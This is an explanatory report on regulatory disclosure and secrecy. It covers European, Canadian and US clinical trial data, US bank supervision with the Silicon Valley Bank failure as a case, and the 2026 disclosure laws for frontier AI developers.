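Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted the later studies, and it chose to hand over the data in return for permission to sell its products. It could claim compensation for the studies from the middle period, but it couldn't stop the agency from publishing them.

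A government can therefore avoid most claims by announcing what it will publish before it collects the information, but this doesn't work for every kind of secret. In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The judges didn't accept that permission to keep selling a legal product was a fair exchange for the companies' recipes.

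### How Europe opened its drug files

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the whole European Union. Under a 2001 law, anyone in the EU can ask for its documents. The agency can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. US judges don't weigh the public interest against commercial harm under Exemption 4.

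At first, EMA treated clinical study reports as secret. In 2007, two Danish researchers asked for the reports on two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. EMA refused, saying publication would harm the manufacturers. The following year, while the researchers were still waiting for the reports, it suspended rimonabant because of psychiatric side effects. They complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case in 2010 after EMA agreed to release the reports. Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU* reports that EMA then stopped treating trial data as commercially confidential and released a lot of it on request.

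AbbVie sued to block the release of reports on Humira, its arthritis drug, and InterMune did the same for its lung drug Esbriet. In April 2013, the EU's General Court ordered EMA to hold back the documents until it had decided the cases. According to *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013), EMA's lawyers then advised it to refuse other requests for trial data too, so the two lawsuits in effect closed the files on many other drugs.

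The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set those orders aside later that year. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after EMA accepted a new set of redactions (BioWorld, *Abbvie withdraws suit as data transparency legislation gets EU vote*). InterMune withdrew its request for an interim order that June (Murray 2014, *A surprising development*). Neither company got a ruling on whether clinical study reports were confidential.

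When a competitor asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the study report on PTC Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease in the Seife case, PTC argued that courts should presume such reports confidential in full. A legal adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed, but in January 2020 the judges ruled for EMA. They also rejected a similar claim by MSD about toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The court noted that EMA had already redacted some passages before deciding to release the rest. A company that wants to protect more must identify the passage and explain how its release would cause concrete harm.

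Both Duchenne companies feared that competitors would learn from their data. Sarepta succeeded partly because the American court accepted a general explanation of how rivals could benefit, while PTC lost because it hadn't linked the alleged harm to particular passages.

### What companies tried to black out

Answering requests one at a time is slow, and only the person who asks gets the documents. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, EMA publishes clinical reports on its website without waiting for a request, including reports on drugs it rejected and applications that companies withdrew. Publication began in October 2016.

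The company sends EMA a copy with its proposed redactions marked. For each commercial redaction, it must explain how publication could undermine its legitimate economic interest. EMA accepts or rejects each proposal, and the company prepares a final version. If the company disagrees with EMA's decision, it can go to court, and EMA keeps the disputed passages blacked out while a judge considers whether to block their release.

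EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) reports that EMA published 3,279 documents on 50 medicines in the first year. Companies made 454 proposals to redact commercial information. EMA accepted 24% and rejected the other 345. It rejected 172 because the information was already public and 216 because the company hadn't justified its claim well enough (some proposals failed for both reasons). Of about 1.3 million pages published, 134 contained commercial redactions, or roughly one in 10,000.

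The secrets that EMA accepted were mostly technical. The largest group, with 39 redactions, covered the exact amounts of ingredients in a product. Another 24 covered laboratory methods, and 18 covered plans for developing the drug further.

These figures suggest that companies, left to themselves, would black out several times as much as they can justify. They don't prove that only one page in 10,000 contains a real secret, because Policy 0070 covers clinical reports and summaries, while most manufacturing details are in other parts of the application. Companies can also write reports with publication in mind. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* quotes advice from an official at the drug company Janssen to keep confidential information out of the reports. That does little harm if the company gives EMA the same information elsewhere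 in its application, but it would do more if EMA never received it.

### Protecting the patients

Commercial secrets cause fewer gaps in the published reports than patient privacy does. Companies must remove patients' names and ID numbers, and must also deal with details that could identify someone in combination, such as age, country and a rare illness.

One method is to estimate the risk that someone could pick out a patient and keep it at or below 0.09, or about 1 in 11. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has only one 71-year-old Danish man. Anyone who knows he took part can find his record. If the company changes his age to "70 to 79" and his country to "Europe", he may look the same as 11 other men in the trial. The chance of choosing the right record is then

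1 / 12 ≈ 0.083,

and readers can still see that he was an older European man.

In the first year, companies used the numerical threshold in only four of 54 applications and mostly blacked out personal details instead of making them less exact. In 27 applications, they blacked out every case narrative, the account of what happened to an individual patient. These narratives can be the best evidence of whether a drug caused a death or a suicide attempt. A report with no commercial redactions could therefore still lack the pages a researcher needed most.

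EMA has since become stricter. In its *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025), EMA tells companies not to remove whole narratives as a rule and to leave side effects visible by default. Companies must explain why any exception is necessary. Nobody reported identifying a patient from the first year's documents, although in one case readers could see through the redactions until a member of the public alerted EMA.

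### Five years with few new files

EMA suspended publication in December 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam after Britain voted to leave the EU. The pandemic then delayed a return to normal publication. From 2020, EMA published files on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments but no new files on other medicines.

The Covid-19 files contained few commercial secrets. Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, reports that companies proposed commercial redactions in only seven of the 46 applications and variations that EMA published in 2022, compared with 28 of 54 in the first year. EMA accepted some of the proposed redactions in three cases. Companies may have learned that weak claims would fail, though many of the 2022 files also concerned the same few products.

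EMA restarted the policy for new active substances in September 2023 and extended it in May 2025 to other applications, including those for new uses of existing drugs. The policy no longer covers generic drugs. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 applications that year, about as many as in 2024 and more than in the policy's first year.

The restart didn't cover most drugs that EMA assessed during the suspension. Researchers who want the reports on those drugs generally have to request them individually. Policy 0070 is EMA's own policy, so the agency could stop publishing for that long when it was short of staff. It still had to answer individual requests, which people have a legal right to make.

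### What reviewers found in the Tamiflu reports

Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu in the 2000s. Many believed it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article that combined ten trials run by the manufacturer, Roche. Journals had published only two of the ten in full.

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the article in its own review. In 2009, the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that nobody could check the other eight trials. Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues asked Roche for the data, but Roche wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they refused. EMA gave them some of the study reports in 2011. Roche released the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by *The BMJ*.

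The Cochrane team published its new review in 2014, using reports on 20 Tamiflu trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Doctors reported pneumonia in fewer patients on Tamiflu, but the difference disappeared in trials that used stricter methods of diagnosis. Tamiflu also caused more nausea and vomiting than the reviewers had expected from short journal articles.

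In 2015, an analysis of individual patients' data from nine trials found that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions and chest infections among people with confirmed flu. A foundation that had received money from Roche funded the researchers. The Cochrane team had instead counted everyone who took the drug, because doctors often prescribe it before they have a test result. The team also argued that Tamiflu could affect the antibody tests used to confirm flu, which would make the confirmed cases an unreliable group. A 2023 review of 15 trials again found no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

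Access to the files changed what doctors could reasonably believe about Tamiflu, though it didn't stop governments from stockpiling the drug. It also revealed a disagreement among regulators that the public hadn't noticed. The FDA, which had the trial data, had long required the label to say that Tamiflu hadn't been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while other US health officials were still citing the 2003 article to say that it could prevent them.

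### Canada's rules and American rejection letters

Health Canada used to let researchers see trial data only if they promised to keep them secret. Peter Doshi, a member of the Cochrane team, refused to sign such a promise for data on Tamiflu and several vaccines. In 2018, a Canadian judge ruled that Health Canada had acted unreasonably, because Parliament had passed a law in 2014 to make drug safety more transparent.

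Under Canadian regulations changed in 2019, clinical information stops being confidential once Health Canada approves or rejects a drug, or the company withdraws its application. A company can still protect details of test methods that only it uses, and data that it didn't rely on to support the proposed use of the drug. Because a company has to fit one of these two narrow exceptions, it has less room to argue than under the European test. The rules also cover higher-risk medical devices, and people can request older files.

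| | When clinical reports become available | What a company must show to protect a passage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | On request, after the FDA has applied its redactions | It customarily keeps the information private, and release would foreseeably harm it |
| European Union | EMA publishes them after deciding on the drug | Release could undermine its legitimate economic interest |
| Canada | After the final decision, by publication or on request | The information fits a listed exception |

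EMA and Health Canada are piloting a scheme in which one agency reviews a company's redactions and both publish the result, so the company has to justify them only once.

The FDA publishes its own reviews of new drugs but doesn't routinely publish companies' study reports. It started a small pilot scheme to publish them in 2018, and only one company took part. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, called complete response letters, which explain why it can't approve an application in its present form. This first group concerned drugs it had since approved. In September, it added letters about drugs it hadn't approved and said it would publish new ones soon after sending them.

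The letters matter because companies had described them selectively. In a 2015 study, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only about 15% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial on either issue, the company left this out about 40% of the time. Investors can sue over such half-truths, but they may never discover them without seeing the letter. Publication lets journalists and investors check the company's account against the letter itself, although the FDA still redacts confidential information and the letters don't contain the underlying data.

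### How much does openness cost drug companies?

The industry's main argument is about incentives. If rivals can learn from a company's expensive trials for nothing, the company has less reason to run them. A small difference in timing can be valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug earns $500 million a year and a published report has a 2% chance of helping a rival reach the market six months sooner and take a fifth of those earnings. The expected loss is

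0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $500 million = $1 million.

If the chance were 50%, it would be $25 million, so the argument depends on how often rivals can really use what they read.

EFPIA's *Submission of comments on “External guidance on the procedural aspects* (2015), from the European drug industry's trade association, argued that a company can demonstrate this kind of harm only after it has happened, when it is too late for a court to help. EFPIA therefore wanted EMA to err on the side of caution. Publication cannot be undone, but if a company only has to say that harm is possible, it can protect almost any page. EMA's first-year figures show that many such claims were for publicly available information.

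Competitors read the files. In EMA's 2017 survey, 62% of the 131 respondents had links to the drug industry, and some said they used the site to track rivals. The industry also made most of the 732 requests for documents that EMA received in 2025. The reports therefore have some commercial value, but well-documented cases of a company losing sales because a rival read its study report are hard to find. The evidence is incomplete because a company may not know why a rival moved faster, and the rival has no reason to explain.

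Patents also protect companies, and they still apply after a report becomes public. In the EU, a generic manufacturer generally can't rely on the original company's trial data for eight years or sell its copy for ten. EMA's terms also forbid using published reports to get a drug approved, but they are harder to enforce outside the EU, which was one of EFPIA's concerns.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details of manufacturing and laboratory methods, which a rival can copy directly and most outside reviewers don't need, and hardest to justify for evidence that a drug failed or harmed people. Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) found that companies were more than twice as likely to abandon a drug project after a competitor working on the same disease with the same technology reported a failure. The company that reports the failure gets nothing for the information, but its competitor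 saves money and patients avoid a trial of a drug that probably won't work.

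## Bank supervision: confidential findings and the risk of capture

Drug regulators black out parts of a company's file and publish the rest. American bank examiners can read nearly all of a bank's internal records but publish almost nothing about individual banks. Outsiders, including the bank's own shareholders, normally can't find out what the examiners discovered or whether they acted on it.

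Three federal agencies do most bank supervision. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) oversees some state-chartered banks and the parent companies of banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures up to $250,000 of a customer's deposits at each bank, oversees most other state-chartered banks. State regulators also examine state-chartered banks.

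### How examiners work

Most small banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months. A large bank has a dedicated team of examiners year-round, similar to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The team meets managers regularly, reads internal risk reports and examines particular subjects in depth, such as how the bank would raise cash in a crisis. The Federal Reserve also runs "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners compare the same practices across several large banks.

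Examiners rate every insured bank on six components, whose initials spell CAMELS.

| Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | Whether the owners' money could absorb likely losses |
| Asset quality | Whether borrowers will repay |
| Management | Whether directors and managers understand and control the risks |
| Earnings | Whether profits are large and steady enough |
| Liquidity | Whether the bank could pay everyone who wants their money back |
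| Sensitivity to market risk | How much changes in interest rates and prices would hurt |

Examiners score each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). One serious weakness can worsen the overall score, which isn't an average of the component scores. A bank with a score of 3 or worse usually pays more for deposit insurance and may have trouble getting permission to buy other banks. The Fed rates the largest banks' parent companies separately, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

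When examiners want a bank to fix something, they issue a finding called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it's urgent. If that doesn't work, the agency can draw up a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that normally stays confidential. After that, the agency can issue a formal order, which is usually public and can be enforced with fines.

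### Who owns the findings

Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes confidential supervisory information as the examination records and letters that the bank examination privilege protects. That privilege lets an agency withhold records in a lawsuit, although a judge can overrule it. The information includes ratings and findings, and it belongs to the agency even when it is in the bank's own files.

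A bank's directors and staff can read confidential supervisory information when they need it for their work. To share it with anyone else, the bank has generally needed its supervisor's permission or a specific exception. In 2020 the Fed let the banks it oversees share the information with all their affiliates and with service providers, according to Regulatory Report.

A bank therefore can't tell investors its CAMELS rating, even if the rating is material. It must still disclose the underlying facts, such as loan losses, when securities law requires it.

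### Why ratings are secret

Bank supervisors keep their findings confidential partly so that banks will be candid with them, and the nuclear industry keeps its peer reviews confidential for the same reason. Since 2006, banks have even been able to show examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from others.

The other reason is the fear of bank runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $15 million in cash and $95 million in good loans, so it can repay everyone if it has time. If it had to sell the loans in a day, it might get only 80% of their value, which would give it

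$15 million + (0.80 × $95 million) = $91 million.

The last depositors in the queue would lose $9 million between them. A depositor who expects the others to run should run too, even if she thinks the bank is sound. Publishing a bad rating could start a run and destroy a bank that examiners were trying to repair. Insured depositors have little reason to run, so the danger is greatest at banks whose customers each hold far more than the $250,000 insurance limit.

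Secrecy also hides examiners' mistakes from outsiders, at least until a bank fails. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund a lot of money, the supervisor's inspector general has to investigate. The public therefore gets detailed accounts of how examiners handled banks that collapsed and almost nothing about banks that survived, so it is hard to know how typical those cases are.

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

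Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Fed published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with many letters and ratings that it would normally have kept confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explains that the Fed released them because the events were exceptional.

SVB mainly served technology start-ups. As investors poured money into these companies, the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds, mostly mortgage securities backed by the government. These were very likely to pay out in the end, but they lose market value when interest rates rise. At the end of 2022, SVB had $91 billion of bonds that it planned to hold until they matured. Their average duration, a measure of sensitivity to interest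 rates, was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point would reduce their value by about

0.062 × $91 billion = $5.6 billion.

Examiners had noticed many of SVB's weaknesses well before it failed.

| Date | What examiners found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | SVB was exceeding its own limits on long-term interest rate risk | Gave informal advice and kept market risk at 2 |
| May 2021 | Managers reacted to some risks instead of anticipating them | Rated management 2 and liquidity 1 |
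| November 2021 | SVB's plans for a cash crisis were unrealistic | Issued six findings but didn't change the liquidity rating |
| May 2022 | The board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | These problems were serious enough for a downgrade | Lowered the management and overall ratings to 3 and liquidity to 2 |
| November 2022 | SVB's interest rate forecasts were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned to lower market risk to 3 |

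SVB failed before examiners could send the last downgrade. It had 31 open findings by then, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Only seven of the 31 were about liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that caused SVB to fail, while thirteen were about computer systems and data.

### Why they didn't act sooner

SVB's earlier good ratings made it harder for examiners to downgrade the bank. In 2021 SVB became large enough to need a bigger, more experienced team of examiners. The new team considered a downgrade that autumn, but the previous team had rated SVB satisfactory only months before. Fed officials decided they needed more evidence and postponed the new ratings until August 2022. The downgrade was supposed to lead to a memorandum of understanding. Officials at several offices had to agree on the text, and they were still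 revising it when the bank failed.

SVB's good profits also reassured examiners. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a single examiner had sometimes covered interest rates, liquidity and the bank's financial models in two or three weeks. The new team planned a full examination of interest rate risk but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

In August 2022, SVB's own stress test showed that it could be about $18 billion short of cash within 30 days of a crisis. The reviewers concluded that this broke a federal rule, but SVB and its examiners had treated it as an "operational" shortfall. In October, SVB's managers changed some assumptions in the test, which cut the cash it seemed to need by about $13 billion without adding to its reserves. Examiners knew about the change and planned to look into it the following year.

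Examiners told the reviewers that they had also felt pressure from the Fed's leadership to reduce the burden on banks and to have stronger evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. While SVB was growing fast between 2017 and 2020, the time examiners were scheduled to spend on it fell by more than 40%, partly because of the pandemic.

The Fed's internal checks on its examiners didn't catch the problem either. Staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the team responsible for SVB. On 14 February 2023, staff briefed the Fed's governors, for information only, on banks with large losses on their bonds and used SVB as an example, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

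On 8 March, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and SVB expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits.

### What the public could have seen

SVB's published balance sheet showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth $15 billion less than their book value. The bank had only $16 billion of equity, according to ICAEW's *Chart of the week*, so selling all those bonds would have wiped out almost all of it. Official filings also showed that about 94% of its deposits were uninsured.

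Some investors noticed SVB's problems. Bets against its shares had been rising since April 2022, and the *Financial Times* wrote about its bonds two weeks before the run. But on 1 March, 12 analysts recommended buying the shares, 11 holding them and only one selling, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The main credit rating agencies hadn't changed their ratings by then.

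Publishing SVB's CAMELS ratings wouldn't necessarily have helped, because in early 2022 its liquidity rating was still 1, the best score. The written findings were much more informative. In an August 2022 letter, later released by the Federal Reserve (2023), examiners said that SVB's risk management hadn't kept up with its growth. If the six liquidity findings had come out in November 2021, customers might have left before interest rates rose, when SVB could have sold its bonds at a much smaller loss. Publication might also have started the run 16 months earlier.

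The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) agreed with the review that supervision hadn't kept pace with SVB and that examiners should have looked harder at rising interest rates. The review's claim that pressure from the Fed's leadership made examiners less assertive is more controversial. Michael Barr, who commissioned the review, had taken over supervision from the officials whose policies it criticised. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, complained that the other governors hadn't reviewed it before publication and called for an independent investigation.

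### Were the examiners captured?

Capture is the drift of a regulator's judgement towards the interests of those it oversees. The reviewers found no evidence of unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors, although the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors from 2019. Such directors don't oversee bank examinations, and Fed officials in Washington handled several of SVB's applications because of his position. SVB's examiners may simply have been cautious, overstretched or wrong, which can look much the same as capture from outside.

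More direct evidence comes from New York. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. In a 2009 draft report based on staff interviews, Beim and Christopher McCurdy found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, especially profitable ones, and that the need for consensus delayed decisions, as the Federal Reserve later acknowledged. One person told them that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. The evidence came from a small number of interviews, but with people describing their own workplace.

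Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to soften this conclusion. The New York Fed fired her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, a senior colleague called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady", but the team didn't stop it.

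The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the guidance she relied on wasn't legally binding, so no court decided whether the examiners had been too soft. The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, told the Senate that a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer. If he was right, some of the politeness on the tapes was a way of getting information. The tapes show examiners were reluctant to confront Goldman, but excerpts from one team can't show how common this was.

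### Two examiners, one bank

A better test for leniency is to compare different examiners' ratings of the same bank. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the agencies can choose who comes next. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014).

Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures.

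This is strong evidence that a rating depends on who gives it, but it doesn't prove that banks had captured the state examiners. The researchers found that state examiners paid more attention to the local economy and sometimes had fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks.

### The revolving door

An examiner who hopes for a job at a bank might go easy on it. She might instead be strict, because a bank that faces tough, complicated supervision will pay more for someone who understands it.

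Most of the evidence from banking doesn't support the first theory. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied regulators' published CVs and found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster found that financial firms tended to become less risky after hiring former regulators. But these firms may have already decided to be more careful and hired the regulators for that reason.

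In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of capture among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. The extra patents were of lower quality. The study measures individual decisions, so it is more convincing than studies of job changes. Outsiders can't easily repeat it for banks because supervisors' ratings are confidential.

Former examiners can also bring confidential information to the banks that hire them. In 2014, Goldman fired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, after he obtained confidential documents from a former colleague at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty to theft. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Fed.

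### Does more supervision make banks safer?

Examiners spend more time on risky banks, so simply comparing hours with risk would make supervision look harmful. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) by using the fact that each of the Fed's 12 districts gives its largest banks extra attention. A bank in one district can therefore get extra attention while a bank of the same size in another district doesn't.

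The banks that received extra supervisory attention had less risky loans and steadier results, yet grew just as fast and made similar profits. The researchers matched banks on size and other characteristics, though the districts may still have differed in ways they couldn't measure.

A chance disruption to supervision in 1983 supports their conclusion. The office that supervised savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders that take deposits) in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff stayed behind. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that lenders in the region then took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere. Supervision can evidently reduce risk even if some examiners are too lenient.

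### When supervisors publish: stress tests

In a stress test, the Fed estimates how much a large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. Unlike ratings, the results are public, and they determine how much capital the bank must have. Suppose a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets, would fall to 9% in the recession, and plans dividends worth 0.5%. It needs the basic minimum of 4.5% plus a buffer for the loss and the dividends:

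4.5% + (12% − 9%) + 0.5% = 8%.

In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the government published test results for 19 large banks. Ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in new capital. Publishing the results didn't cause a run. Investors had already worked out which banks were weak but not how weak, according to *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010). The Treasury had also promised to provide capital to banks that couldn't raise it themselves.

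Europe's early stress tests were less credible. In July 2010, regulators passed Ireland's two largest banks, and Ireland needed an international rescue that November. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a bailout in October. Publishing results can calm depositors only if they believe them, and a lenient test can give false comfort.

The current US debate is about how much of the test itself to disclose. Banks say they can't plan or correct mistakes if the Fed hides the models behind the results, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Barr opposed this because banks could adjust their assets to do well on the test without becoming safer. SVB's changes to its own stress test show why he might worry. But publishing the models would also let outsiders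 find what the models miss. SVB was not yet due to take the Fed's test. Even if it had taken it, the test would probably have missed the bank's biggest problem, because the main 2022 scenario assumed low interest rates.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Regulators have drawn a different lesson from SVB than Barr did. Bowman, who took over bank supervision at the Fed in 2025, thinks examiners spend too much time on paperwork and too little on financial risk.

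| Change | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Large banks' parent companies can count as "well managed" with one deficient rating | Final since November 2025 |
| FDIC and OCC findings limited to material financial risks and legal violations | Proposed in October 2025; not final by June 2026 |
| Less weight on management in CAMELS ratings | Proposed in May 2026; comments closed on 17 August |
| More freedom for banks to share confidential findings | Proposed by the FDIC in June and the OCC in August 2026 |

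The Fed didn't join the proposal on findings, according to Morgan Lewis's *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). The proposed change could have helped at SVB if examiners had spent less time on computer systems and more on interest rates. But examiners there already struggled to prove that weak management would lead to losses, and the proposal's higher standard of proof would probably have delayed them further.

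The CAMELS proposal has a similar problem. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) explains that the management score would no longer get special consideration in the overall rating. Manatt's *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* says that examiners setting the management score would also stop considering how well managers respond to auditors and supervisors. In August 2022, management was SVB's only component rated worse than 2, yet examiners lowered the bank's overall rating to 3. Under the proposed rules, SVB might have kept its 2. Its parent company had one deficient rating out of three and would have counted as well managed under the Fed's new rule.

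FDIC chairman Travis Hill supports the CAMELS changes because they focus on risks that materially affect a bank's finances. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who runs the OCC, thinks they don't go far enough, because the management score can still count weaknesses that other scores already cover (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

The secrecy proposals would mostly help banks' business partners. A bank could show supervisors' findings about it to service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time. The FDIC's version would also cover the hiring of senior executives, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for small banks that had lobbied for the change. The OCC says in *Bulletin 2026-37* (2026) that it also wants enough transparency for the public to hold it accountable. Its proposal would limit heightened confidentiality to 25 years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026),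 so a rating from 2026 could keep that protection until 2051.

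## What frontier AI developers must disclose, and the record of 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for many of the same companies.

SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency. He signed SB 53 a year later, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as requiring transparency instead of regulatory control.

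### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large developers.

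Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

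The company writes its own framework, and a California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what the company discloses. A company can therefore write a framework that contains few commitments it could break.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. The basic report covers facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Release means giving the model to other people, not counting outside testers, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

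A third duty partly fills that gap. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose, large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A nuclear operator's event report must cover much more. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim or the public.

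### Redactions, public records and fines

A developer can redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. No agency has to approve the redactions first. Europe's medicines agency rejected most of the commercial redactions that drug companies proposed, so AI companies may well be removing more than they could justify to a reviewer.

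Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That makes sense while a company is still fixing a weakness, but less so years later. The exemption has no time limit and doesn't require anyone to show that release would do harm.

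SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and it applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

SB 53 also bans retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Employees exposed more of the corporate frauds described above than auditors or the SEC did, so these protections may be among the law's more useful parts. They don't cover most of a company's staff, although older California law gives the rest some protection.

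### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had happened. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028.

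The EU relies more on private reports to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California makes companies publish information that the EU's AI Act makes them give directly to regulators. The Act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must keep technical documents ready for the European Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents to it "without undue delay".

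A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and to report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| Duty | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Outside check | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
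|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Public | Being a large developer | Review yearly; publish material changes in 30 days | None required | Company can redact | $1 million per violation |
| California: model report | Public | Release of a new or substantially changed model | By release | None required | Company can redact | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
| California: internal risk summary | Cal OES | An assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | None required | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation |
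| California: incident report | Cal OES | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES must review the report | Exempt from public records law | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
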